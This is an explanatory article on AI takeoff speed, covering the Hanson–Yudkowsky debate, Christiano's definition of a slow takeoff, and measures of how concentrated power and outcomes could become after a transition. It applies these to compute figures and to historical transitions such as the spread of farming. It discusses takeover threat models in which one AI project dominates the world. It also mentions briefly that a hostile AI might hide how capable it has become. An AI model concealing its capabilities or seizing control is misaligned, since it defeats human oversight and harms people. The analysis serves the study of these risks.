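# Intelligence explosion or gradual emergence: how the speed and size of AI capability jumps affect who wins and how widely outcomes vary

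## What is the dispute about?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapidly accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems that improve AI systems. Gradual emergence is the rival expectation that advanced AI will arrive through many improvements, spread over years and over many developers. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the best-known debate about these views in 2008, on a blog they shared. They disagreed about how machines would improve, and about whether the first project to build a very capable AI would end up controlling most of the world or be one rich participant among many.

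In this debate, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A takeoff may be fast or slow. The "first mover" is whoever reaches the new technology, or the new rate of growth, before anyone else.

### How AI systems improve, and Good's argument

Progress in AI depends on four inputs. Computing power lets developers train larger systems and train them for longer. Better algorithms get the same result from less computation. Systems learn from data, which includes text, images, computer code and records of tasks done well or badly. Research labour is the work of the people who invent the algorithms, choose the data and run the experiments.

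The slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* uses a quantity called effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. A developer who doubles the computation and finds a method twice as efficient quadruples effective compute. The presentation also describes feedback loops in which AI progress leads to more AI progress. More capable AI automates more tasks, and the economic gains attract investment that pays for better AI. Automation also speeds up work on hardware, which makes computation cheaper. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can also help develop better AI.

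The British mathematician I. J. Good built an argument on that last loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He began by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

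Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the worry that machines would soon outstrip people to a 1951 text by Alan Turing, and finds that Good described the explosion in 1959, before he wrote the paragraph that people now quote. Yudkowsky opened his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with that paragraph, and the mathematician and novelist Vinge reproduced two parts of it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. In one, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. In the other, he called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later became the subject of a field of research.

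In his short paragraph, Good did not estimate how long each round of redesign would take or how much it would improve the machine. If the first round improved it by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the machine would keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% better than it started. Good also did not say who would own the machine or whether anyone else would have one nearly as good.

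### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. Yudkowsky worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute later collected their exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is the debaters' slang for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities.

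Hanson began in November 2008 with a thought experiment. An imaginary company called UberTool has found a set of tools that help make one another. It improves them in a closed loop, keeps the main improvements to itself, and reveals itself only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. A few days later he came to his main question: if that plan is not reasonable, why is it reasonable to expect a small team's AI to improve itself and take over the world? Yudkowsky thought the feedback was much stronger when a mind improves itself.

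On 18 November Hanson listed what the two of them agreed on, and it was a lot. Machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact. It would more likely than not appear within a century. Some people ought to be working on how to make it "friendly". They differed modestly over the route. Hanson expected emulations, meaning software copies of particular human brains, to come first, and Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly. (Developers of today's leading systems train them on data, which is neither.)

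The largest disagreement was over whether a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%. Before Yudkowsky had laid out his case, Hanson understood him to put it above 10%. When readers pressed the point, Yudkowsky gave a figure above 70% for the coming century, though by then the participants were describing the event more loosely.

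Hanson's 1% estimate is for a scenario in which one system, written by hand, gains overwhelming power suddenly and without warning. It is not a general forecast that AI will be safe, because it excludes an economy remade by thousands of competing AI systems, however badly that went for people. He never treated 1% as negligible, and in 2011 he told an audience that the chance was small but worth protecting against, and that he was glad Yudkowsky was working on it.

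That audience was at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, where the two debated in person on 29 June 2011. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against. Hanson (2011) gives the motion in *Debating Yudkowsky* as the claim that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, "intelligence explosion first-movers will quickly control a much larger ...". (In the debate transcript, Hanson recalls the wording as "larger" rather than "much larger".) The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

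Hanson called this a "win" but added that it probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates. The result is even weaker evidence than he suggested, because twenty fewer people voted the second time and Yudkowsky's share fell only from 53% to 49%.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both took for granted that AI would transform the world. The motion they debated was about how much of the result would belong to whoever got there first, compared with two earlier upheavals. Yudkowsky pictured a small team adding a few deep insights of its own to the published science, after which its AI would become able to reprogram itself. He used a borrowed phrase for this, "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson agreed that the key question was whether an intelligence explosion would be *local*, but he doubted that any insight would be powerful enough to let one team outrun everyone else.

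### Speed, size and locality

Much of the later argument has suffered because people confuse three properties of AI progress, any of which can occur without the other two. Speed is how fast capability grows in calendar time. Size is how large a single jump is. A jump well above the earlier trend is a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Locality is whether the gain stays within one project for as long as the gain matters.

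Computer chips improved rapidly but fairly smoothly, and buyers all over the world shared in the improvement. For a long stretch, the density of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half. At that rate, density grows roughly a hundred-thousand-fold in 25 years, which is about how long world output now takes to double.

Historical examples of a large jump on its own are harder to find. Early farming comes closest. In an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo found that estimated world output doubled between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. At the pace of the preceding period, a doubling would have taken something like 45,000 years. This huge departure from trend lasted longer than recorded history and belonged to no single group. However, the records are sparse, and a change spread over 6,000 years is more like a rise in the growth rate than a single jump. A clearer example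 has to be hypothetical, such as one in which a laboratory publishes a training method worth five years of ordinary progress, every rival adopts it within weeks, and the field then returns to its old pace.

Locality on its own is the most ordinary case. If a manufacturer has a secret process that cuts its costs by 1% a year, nobody else shares the gain, and few people outside the industry will hear of it.

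Even careful writers conflate these properties. A wiki page, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, usefully sorts the main views by whether each involves an intelligence explosion, a discontinuity and a single dominant project. But it describes a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined. That description combines a sudden jump in capability with one project's gain over the others, so the table has no place for a jump that everybody shares.

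In a remark quoted on the same page, Hanson did not dispute that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's. He said the issue was how fast one AI system would grow relative to the rest of the world. He could therefore accept rapid growth and still reject locality.

### What "slow" means

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), succeeded Hanson as the leading advocate of the view that progress will be gradual. In 2018 he proposed a definition that both camps have used since. Under it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling.

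Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be very fast. A 25-year doubling is growth of about 2.8% a year, a four-year doubling is about 19%, and a one-year doubling is 100%. Kokotajlo compares Christiano's definition with the scale of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for those lasting minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would fall in Bostrom's middle category, which covers months or years. Tom Davidson, who built a detailed model of such a transition, considers the label "slow" a misnomer. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year.

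A small calculation in the discussion under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how rapid a takeoff can be and still count as slow under Christiano's definition. The calculation assumes that AI can replace human workers one for one, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. In the year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as large, total output doubles from 2 units to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output and the total was about 1.01 units. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes it a full doubling. Because this four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling starts, the takeoff is just barely slow, although AI went from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years and to three quarters a year later.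 If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, the takeoff would be fast.

Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be slow. He initially put the probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at roughly 30%. In a reply in that discussion, evidently his, the figure rises to 40–50%, with nearly all of the fast cases close to the boundary between fast and slow.

Yudkowsky argues that economic output is the wrong measure of AI progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports two of his reasons. Regulators can keep useful AI off the market for years, and an AI with hostile aims might hide how capable it had become. In either case, capability rises while economic statistics look normal. The slide presentation on effective compute accordingly distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows.

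Measuring takeoff by doublings has another odd result. Kokotajlo searched history for doublings with no earlier doubling that took at most four times as long, and found two apparent cases, the arrival of farming and the millennium after 4,000 BC. Generalised this way, Christiano's test counts a 6,000-year doubling as a fast takeoff, because it measures how sharply growth accelerates, which is closer to the size of a jump than to its speed.

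### From fast progress to a single winner

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* also sums up why any of this is supposed to matter. With a slow takeoff there is warning, and many companies and governments shape the result. With a fast one, a single actor, whoever has the first such AI, has complete control over the process. Plenty of people in the field reason this way, and the step from speed to control contains several claims:

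1. AI capability arrives in large jumps, or AI systems that do AI research set off an accelerating feedback.
2. The jump or the feedback gives one project a large gain that others cannot match in time.
3. That project turns its gain into control over most of the world's power or resources, a winner-take-all outcome.
4. Control by one actor makes the range of possible outcomes wider than it would be with many actors.

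People accept different parts of the argument. Christiano expects an intelligence explosion but, according to the wiki page, neither a discontinuity nor a single dominant project. According to the same page, Kokotajlo also expects no discontinuity, but he does expect a dominant project, because a project might pull ahead by investing far more than others or by turning a small lead into a large one. Yudkowsky objected to having his case treated as one line of argument. He said he had offered several separate reasons to expect a sudden rise, and that they did not all have to be true.

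In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky gave probabilities of "less than 1%" and "over 10%" to an event that roughly combines three claims: AI advances through jumps or feedback, the gain is large, and one actor controls it. Someone who gives each claim a one-in-five chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 0.8% for all three, while someone who gives each even odds arrives at 12.5%. Neither man is on record as having worked out his figure this way, but differences of about that size at each step are enough to produce the gap between their estimates.

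## What does outcome variance mean, and how can it be measured?

Early in the 2008 debate, Hanson asked readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next lawn mower or mobile phone, and to consider how much better, relative to cost, the best firm's product would be than the second best, the average or the worst. The more the products differ, he wrote, the more each firm should worry that this round of competition will be its last. The post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, lists fifteen factors that widen or narrow the gap, including information leaks and the number of competitors.

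Whether more firms make a contest more unequal depends on which of Hanson's three comparisons you use. He pointed out that extra competitors shrink the best firm's lead over the second best but increase its lead over the average. If product quality follows a bell curve, the best of five firms will, on average, be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and 0.67 above the runner-up. With a hundred firms, the best will be 2.51 above the mean and only 0.36 above the runner-up.

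He added that someone who cared mainly about how well the winner performs would want more variance. A person buying a lawn mower needs only one good mower. If average quality stays the same and the standard deviation doubles, the best of five mowers beats the average by twice as much, which is good for the buyer and bad for most of the firms. A hospital that wants the best possible diagnostic AI might therefore hope for more variance in the same race where a government afraid of falling behind hopes for less.

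A product's quality is also different from its market share. If every customer buys the best mower, a firm whose mower is 1% better gets the whole market. A firm with a mower twice as good may gain very little if customers are loyal. Concerns about a first mover in AI are mainly about its share of power or resources, so most of the measures below describe shares.

### Dominance and bad values

Hanson called his list "Friendliness Factors" and originally described an innovation as unfriendly if it let one competitor severely dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected because he used "friendly" to describe an AI's ultimate values and behaviour. He said a single mind more powerful than any other could be quite friendly if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. He thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title. Hanson reworded the sentence, and Yudkowsky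 then agreed that every factor on the list influences how much, and how soon, people need to worry about an AI's values.

The distinction matters a great deal in Yudkowsky's forecast. When he listed his positions in December 2008, he described two versions of an AI that rapidly improves itself, with power equally concentrated in both. In the version he expected by default, researchers with shallow insights build the AI, its values drift before they freeze for good, and the result is a catastrophe. In the version he hoped for, its builders understand it well enough to guarantee that its values never change, and the result is the best future he could imagine.

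The essay *How far can AI jump* separates the same two worries: that an AI will take over from everyone else, and that this AI will happen to have the wrong values. The essay describes both as unlikely, but someone could easily believe either without the other. For example, a world divided evenly among a thousand ruthless AI systems would have no dominant actor but could still be terrible for people.

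"Variance" can therefore refer to three quantities in this debate:

- **Spread among actors** is how unequal the shares are within one history, once events have run their course.
- **Uncertainty in one actor's prospects** is how widely that actor's share could vary, as it looks beforehand.
- **Uncertainty in the value of the whole outcome** is how much better or worse the world could turn out, whoever ends up with what.

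Outcomes can differ widely among actors even when there is no uncertainty about each actor's prospects. If everyone knows which ticket will win a rigged lottery, for example, the result is certain but as unequal as possible. Even in a fair lottery, outsiders have no reason to care who wins if all the ticket-holders would spend the prize in the same way.

### The concentration index

Economists have a standard way to put a number on the spread among actors. They square each actor's share and add up the squares. With n actors whose shares x₁, x₂, … xₙ sum to 1, the concentration index is

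H = x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²

H equals 1 when one actor has all of the resource and 1/n when n actors have equal shares. Competition authorities use it to judge whether a merger would leave too few firms in a market. If someone picks two units of the resource at random, putting the first back before the second draw, H is the probability that both belong to the same actor.

If five AI developers each hold 20% of some resource, H is 0.2. If they hold 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%, the squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to an H of 0.285. The reciprocal, 1/H, is the number of developers with equal shares that would give the same H, which here is about 3.5.

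The political scientists Ray and Singer faced a similar problem in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*. They wanted to track how concentrated power was among the major states from 1816 to 1965, while the number of those states varied between five and eight. They began by asking which of three divisions is the most unequal: 70, 20 and 10%; 70, 30 and 0%; or 70, 15 and 15%. The answer isn't intuitively clear. H is highest for the second division, at 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the first and 0.535 for the third.

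They wanted an index that runs from 0 to 1, rises whenever a weaker actor loses some of its share to a stronger one, and reflects every actor's share. They were mainly concerned with what happens when the number of actors changes. If ten tiny states with 0.1% each join a system of five equal states, H falls slightly, from 0.20 to 0.196, although the system now contains ten states with almost nothing. That fall makes sense to an economist studying an industry, because ten new firms have entered the market, but it looks backwards to someone studying inequality.

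In another of their examples, a state owns 90% of the military aircraft in a group of three and keeps that share when the group grows to five. If the other states split the remainder evenly, H falls from 0.815 to 0.8125. But the minimum possible value of H, which is 1/n for n actors, also falls. The formula (H − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n) corrects for this by measuring how far H is from its minimum towards 1. On that scale, concentration rises from 0.72 to 0.77. The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, has the opposite defect, because its maximum depends on the number of actors. When one actor holds everything, the index is 0.50 with two actors and 0.67 with three.

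Ray and Singer concluded that how an index should respond to newcomers depends on the research question. For the question of who controls the world after a takeoff, plain H seems the better choice. A hundred new companies with trivial computing power neither weaken nor strengthen the leader's control, so an index that barely changes is about right.

### One actor's prospects

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky wrote down a formula linking concentration to uncertainty. The two formulas below use elementary arithmetic to show which assumptions are needed to get from "one actor wins" to "the range of outcomes is wider".

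Suppose n actors start with equal prospects, and let E[…] denote the average over all the ways events could go. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average.

1. The shares sum to 1 and the actors have equal prospects, so each actor's average share is 1/n.
2. The squared shares sum to H, so their averages sum to E[H]. With equal prospects, each squared share averages E[H]/n.
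3. The variance of one actor's share is therefore E[H]/n − 1/n², which is the same as (E[H] − 1/n)/n.

With five developers, this gives 0 if they are certain to end up with equal shares. If they will end up with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% but chance decides who gets which, it gives (0.285 − 0.2)/5 = 0.017. If one of them will take everything but chance decides which one, it gives (1 − 0.2)/5 = 0.16. Standard deviations are easier to picture. Each developer's expected share is 20%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points in the middle case and 40 in the winner-take-all case.

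If the average of H is replaced by its actual value, the same expression also measures how widely the actors' shares differ from one another after the outcome is settled. It is therefore easy to confuse this spread among actors with the uncertainty about each actor's share. The two are equal only if the actors start with equal prospects (and, strictly, if H itself is predictable).

Without that assumption, the variances of all the actors' shares add up to E[H] minus the sum of the squares of their expected shares. Suppose one of the five developers will take everything, and their chances of doing so are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%. The average variance is then (1 − 0.285)/5 = 0.143, a little below the 0.16 for an even contest. If everyone already knows the winner, the average variance is zero. A government could therefore face an entirely one-sided future with no uncertainty about its own share,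 even if that share is zero.

### The value of the whole outcome

The last quantity requires a judge, which can be any person or standard that rates how good a future is. Let v₁ be the value the judge would place on a world in which actor 1 had everything, v₂ the same for actor 2, and so on. The judge does not know these values in advance. Assume that they all have the same average and variance, s², and that any two have correlation c. When c is 0, learning that one actor would use its power well is no evidence about the others, and when c is 1, either all the actors would use it well or all would use it badly.

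If the value of the whole outcome is the sum of these values weighted by the actors' shares, V = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ, then a developer with 30% of the world contributes 30% of the good or harm it would do with all of it. For given shares, the variance of V has two parts.

1. Each actor contributes its own variance, multiplied by the square of its share. Together these contributions come to H × s².
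2. Each pair of different actors i and j contributes xᵢxⱼ × c × s², counted once in each order. All the products xᵢxⱼ, including those in which i and j are the same actor, sum to 1, because the shares do. The products with i and j equal sum to H, so those with i and j different sum to 1 − H. Together the pairs contribute (1 − H) × c × s².
3. The total is s²[H + (1 − H)c], or s²[c + (1 − c)H].

If the shares are uncertain too, E[H] takes the place of H, as long as the shares do not depend on the values.

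| Shares of the five developers | H | Variance of one developer's share | Variance of the outcome's value, c = 0 | Variance of the outcome's value, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 s² | 0.92 s² |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5% | 0.285 | 0.017 | 0.285 s² | 0.93 s² |
| one has 100% | 1 | 0.16 | 1 s² | 1 s² |

With five developers whose values are unrelated, a single winner makes the variance of the outcome's value five times what it would be with equal shares, because equal shares diversify the risk. At a correlation of 0.9 the increase is only about 9%, since the developers' values are nearly the same. How much control by one actor widens the range of outcomes therefore depends on c as much as on H, and people who debate only how many developers will matter are leaving out c. Correlation can also be negative, when the actors want opposed things. With five actors its minimum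 is −0.25, at which point equal shares cancel out all the uncertainty, because whatever one actor does well is offset by what the others do badly.

This formula can fail if developers' shares are linked to their values. For example, if ruthless developers win more often than careful ones, concentration changes the average outcome as well as its spread. The formula can also fail if the outcome isn't a weighted sum.

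Outcomes can depend on whether an actor's share of power or resources passes a threshold. In an assembly that decides by majority, a party with 51% of the seats gets its way on everything, while one with 49% may get nothing. If control of the world works like that, a small change in shares can decide the whole outcome. If the threshold is low, however, even large changes above it may matter little. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and keep its home planet may be nearly satisfied if friendly actors hold 1% of all resources.

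*Conflict.* If actors fight, the outcome depends on how they treat one another as well as on how each would use its own share. The distribution of power may also affect the chance of war. *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (Ray and Bentley, 2010) traces almost four decades of research on that idea, which Singer and colleagues proposed in 1972. One book from this research calls the concentration of capabilities among the major powers the best single predictor of conflict between states. If something similar holds for AI, the average value of the outcome also depends on H.

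Suppose that any actor, however small, can release something that kills everyone, and that each has an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance of extinction is 5% with one actor and about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) with five. If survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0, the variance of the outcome rises from about 0.05 to 0.18 as power spreads from one actor to five, whereas the weighted sum implies that it would fall. So whether dividing power among many actors makes the future safer depends partly on whether small actors can do damage on the largest scale.

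### Choosing the resource

All these measures use actors' shares of some resource, and the choice of resource can change the answer. In his 2008 blog post *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson measured first movers' gains from earlier transitions mainly by counting descendants. By that measure, he put Western Europe's relative gain from starting the industrial revolution at less than a factor of 2.5, though he added that it had gained more in economic output. One reader replied that the relevant inequality was in power, "as vague as that is".

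Later that year, Hanson chose total capacity to do things, "something like economic product", to measure how much an AI would need to grow to take over the world. He called it the simplest overall measure, and reasoned that whatever can take over a world of ten billion people must be roughly ten billion times bigger than one person. That treats control as proportional to capacity. The record of wars suggests a looser connection, in which a side's share of military power is evidence about who will be in control but can mislead badly. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) cites a study by Ivan Arreguín-Toft of 196 wars over two centuries, in which the side with more military strength and population won only 71% of the time. When the weaker side used an asymmetric strategy, usually guerrilla warfare, it won almost 64% of the time.

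Computing power is a practical measure for AI because researchers can at least estimate it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. If these five were the whole field, H would be 0.22, the same as for about four and a half developers of equal size. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. But using the top of that range for Google DeepMind and the central estimates for the others raises H only to 0.24.

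Counting chips by owner gives a very different distribution, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the combined share of the world's AI computing power owned by the five largest American owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) grew from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Ownership is the better measure if owners could switch off renters' chips in a crisis, but use is better if the best AI will go to whoever runs the most experiments.

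A developer's share of computing power also depends on the total it is measured against. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to purposes other than frontier AI. OpenAI accounts for 28% of the chips the five developers used. But if Google's 5 million chips are a quarter of the world's stock, then the stock is about 20 million and OpenAI used only about 9% of it.

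### Who counts as an actor

By country, the five developers have an H of 1, because all of them are American. This is partly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) began with American developers, which its researchers knew better. Even in the broader ownership figures, though, Chinese companies have just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. A race can therefore look competitive among firms but lopsided among countries, and a citizen of a third country may reasonably care more about the balance among countries.

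The same difficulty arises in Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity*, which observes that Britain, where the industrial revolution began, did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained considerably more relative to outsiders. Whether the first mover did well therefore depends on whether we count Britain or Western Europe as the first mover.

A widely used index of national power in political science expresses each country's capabilities as a share of a group's total. *Measuring national power* (2004) uses mathematical proofs and data on the major powers to show that the index goes wrong when countries join or leave the group. A country's measured power can fall simply because researchers have added another country. Anyone who tracks the leading AI developer's share over several years has to keep the set of developers fixed or adjust for changes in it.

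AI makes it harder to choose which actors to count, because AI systems may themselves become actors. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* argued that differences in how much human groups gained would matter little beside the arrival of a new population of machines. Suppose that five rival companies all run copies of one AI, and that the copies rather than the companies end up making the decisions. One observer might count five actors whose values have a correlation of 1, while another might count a single actor with everything. The formula for the value of the whole outcome gives s² either way, which is an advantage over the concentration index, which gives 0.2 for five actors and 1 for one.

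### When to measure, and against what baseline

Suppose a firm is the only seller of a new product for a year, after which four rivals copy it perfectly and all five split the market equally. H is 1 six months in and 0.2 in year five. Over all five years, in a market of constant size, the pioneer has 36% of sales and each rival has 16%, so H is 0.23. All three figures are correct. The first matters if the pioneer can do something irreversible during its year alone, such as buying its future rivals or preventing them from starting. If it can't, the other two matter more.

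Calendar time may be the wrong scale. Hanson suggested that first movers' gains had shrunk from one transition to the next partly because growth had sped up and generations had not shortened as quickly. If a first mover's head start lasts for a fixed fraction of the economy's doubling time, faster doubling leaves fewer generations in which its descendants can displace everyone else's. He admitted that this explanation was sensitive to changes in generation times. It might not hold for software that can copy itself in minutes.

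Some spread in outcomes would occur even without a transition, and a fair measure has to subtract it. Hanson's post *Natural Genocide* describes a model of this. Each round divides a population of constant size into halves, picks one half at random, deletes half of its members, and replaces them with copies of members of the other half. A family line that lies wholly within one half is equally likely to shrink by half or grow by half, so its expected size never changes. But one gain and one loss leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting size, and five of each leave it at about 24%. Hanson used a milder version, in which families are only partly concentrated in one half. In that version, the typical line falls to about half its size after ten rounds, and a line that began with a thousand members has probably died out after a hundred rounds.

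In this model, the descendants of a few eventually end up with everything through luck alone, without any innovation or first mover. Actual countries show something similar. Russett (1967), in *Is There a Long-Run Trend Toward Concentration in the International System?*, found that national populations roughly followed the pattern that random growth produces, with a few very large nations and many small ones. He also found that concentration had barely changed over the preceding decades. We should therefore attribute to a transition only the inequality beyond what the same actors would have reached anyway over the same period. This correction is probably small for a takeoff lasting a few years, but it could be very large for the spread of farming, which took thousands of years.

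### Equal variances, unequal dangers

Three other measures compete with variance, and each can move when variance does not.

The *growth factor of the first mover's share* is its share afterwards divided by its share before. It suits historical comparisons because it can be calculated without data on other actors, and it is close to what the 2011 debate motion was about. However, it depends heavily on the actor's starting share. An actor that starts with 20% cannot have a growth factor above five. A village that grows from 0.01% of the world's population to 1% has multiplied its share by a hundred and is still a minor power. A developer that goes from 40% to 80% has only doubled its share, but it now dominates. If its four rivals shrink in proportion, H more than doubles, from 0.285 to 0.65.

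The *spread of log shares* treats every doubling alike, whether from 1 to 2% or from 20 to 40%, so it suits processes like Hanson's family lines, in which luck multiplies or divides. For the five unequal developers, the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of their shares is about 0.75. If the smallest developer's share falls from 5% to 0.05% and the others split the difference equally, the spread more than triples, to about 2.5, while H rises only from 0.285 to 0.31. The measure is therefore very good at detecting that an actor is close to elimination but poor at detecting that one is close to control. It becomes infinite if any actor ends with nothing.

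The *probability that one actor passes a set share*, say half of everything, is closest to what people fear. Consider two futures for the five developers. In the first, they are certain to finish with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%, but chance decides who gets which share. In the second, there is a 10.6% chance that a single developer takes everything and an 89.4% chance that all five finish equal. The average H is 0.285 in both, so each developer faces the same variance in its share, 0.017. But the chance that someone ends up with more than half is zero in the first and 10.6% in the second. A person who wanted above all to prevent a dictatorship would strongly prefer the first, even though the variance is the same. The weakness of this measure is that somebody has to choose the cutoff, and if it is half, a developer at 49% counts the same as one at 5%.

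Variance also doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. Suppose one policy brings a 99% chance of a future 1 point better than expected on some scale, and a 1% chance of one 99 points worse. Another brings a 99% chance of a future 1 point worse than expected, and a 1% chance of one 99 points better. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 99, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them, because the rare event is a disaster under the first policy and a windfall under the second.

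The same applies to Yudkowsky's two versions of a self-improving AI. If a single winner makes the variance of the outcome's value five times larger, and the distribution is symmetrical around its average, then both his catastrophe and his best future become more likely relative to the middling outcomes. If the distribution is lopsided because good values are much harder to build into an AI than bad ones, nearly all the added spread could be on the bad side. In the extreme case, a transition that was certain to kill everyone would have a variance of zero.

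## How unequal were the results of earlier transitions?

In June 2008, five months before the main debate, Hanson looked at how much the pioneers of earlier transitions had gained over everyone else. Their advantage seemed to have shrunk each time, so in *Outside View of Singularity* he concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

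Hanson's *History of Transition Inequality* gives data on earlier transitions. One of the oldest cases is the arrival of multicellular organisms, when a lineage that was probably tiny at first came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. Early humans did almost as well. Later waves of migrants out of Africa seem to have displaced earlier waves almost completely, which fits the roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA that most people outside Africa carry today. Hanson also mentions the groups of about seventy people who apparently colonised Polynesia and the New World, but these are weaker examples because the groups had nobody to displace.

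The first farmers had a smaller advantage. Hanson wrote that invading farmers supplied about 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, and that locals supplied the rest because they learned the invaders' techniques fast enough to survive. For the industrial revolution, he put Western Europe's share of world population at about 18% in 1500 and doubted that more than half of people today descend from the Western Europeans of that time. He used those two figures to set an upper limit of 2.5 on the region's gain.

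An increase from 18% to 50% is a factor of about 2.8, not 2.5. To get 2.5, Western Europe would have to start at 20% or finish at 45%. The error hardly matters because population figures for 1500 are rough. A starting share of 13%, for example, would make the factor 3.8.

A bigger problem is that the farming and industrial figures measure different things. The farming figure is a share of ancestry, while the industrial figure is the share of people with at least one Western European ancestor from 1500. Five hundred years is about twenty generations, so each person's family tree has about a million places at that date, and one Western European in any of them is enough for the person to count. If half the world's people count but only half of their ancestry is Western European, the region's share of ancestry is 25% and its gain is a factor of 1.4.

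Hanson also gave no starting share for the farmers, so their gain can't be compared with a factor of 2.5. If the farmers started as 1% of a region's population and ended up with 20–50% of its ancestry, their share grew by a factor of 20 to 50. That would support his claim that farming was more unequal than industry, but the 1% is only an illustration.

### Farming and ancient DNA

Most of what geneticists have learned about early farmers since 2008 comes from sequencing DNA from skeletons. Some early studies of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, suggested a large contribution from local hunter-gatherers. Whole genomes have since changed that view. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) reports that farmers from the Near East supplied more than 75% of ancestry across Neolithic Europe.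 For particular populations, *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* gives a range of about 40% to 98%.

Geography explains some of that variation. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) analysed the genomes of more than 1,600 ancient people and found a genetic boundary running from the Black Sea to the Baltic. Farmers replaced hunter-gatherers almost totally in many areas west of the boundary, while ancestry to the east barely changed over the same period.

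*Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA* gives an estimate inside Hanson's range, attributing only 25% of Central European ancestry to early farmers, but its model leaves out a later migration. Around 5,000 years ago, herders related to the Yamnaya culture spread from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and within about a thousand years they had changed the ancestry of most of Europe again. The farmers' descendants therefore lost part of their share to people who had not pioneered farming. 20–50% may be a reasonable figure for early farmers' share of some modern Europeans' ancestry, but it badly understates how far farmers displaced the hunter-gatherers they met.

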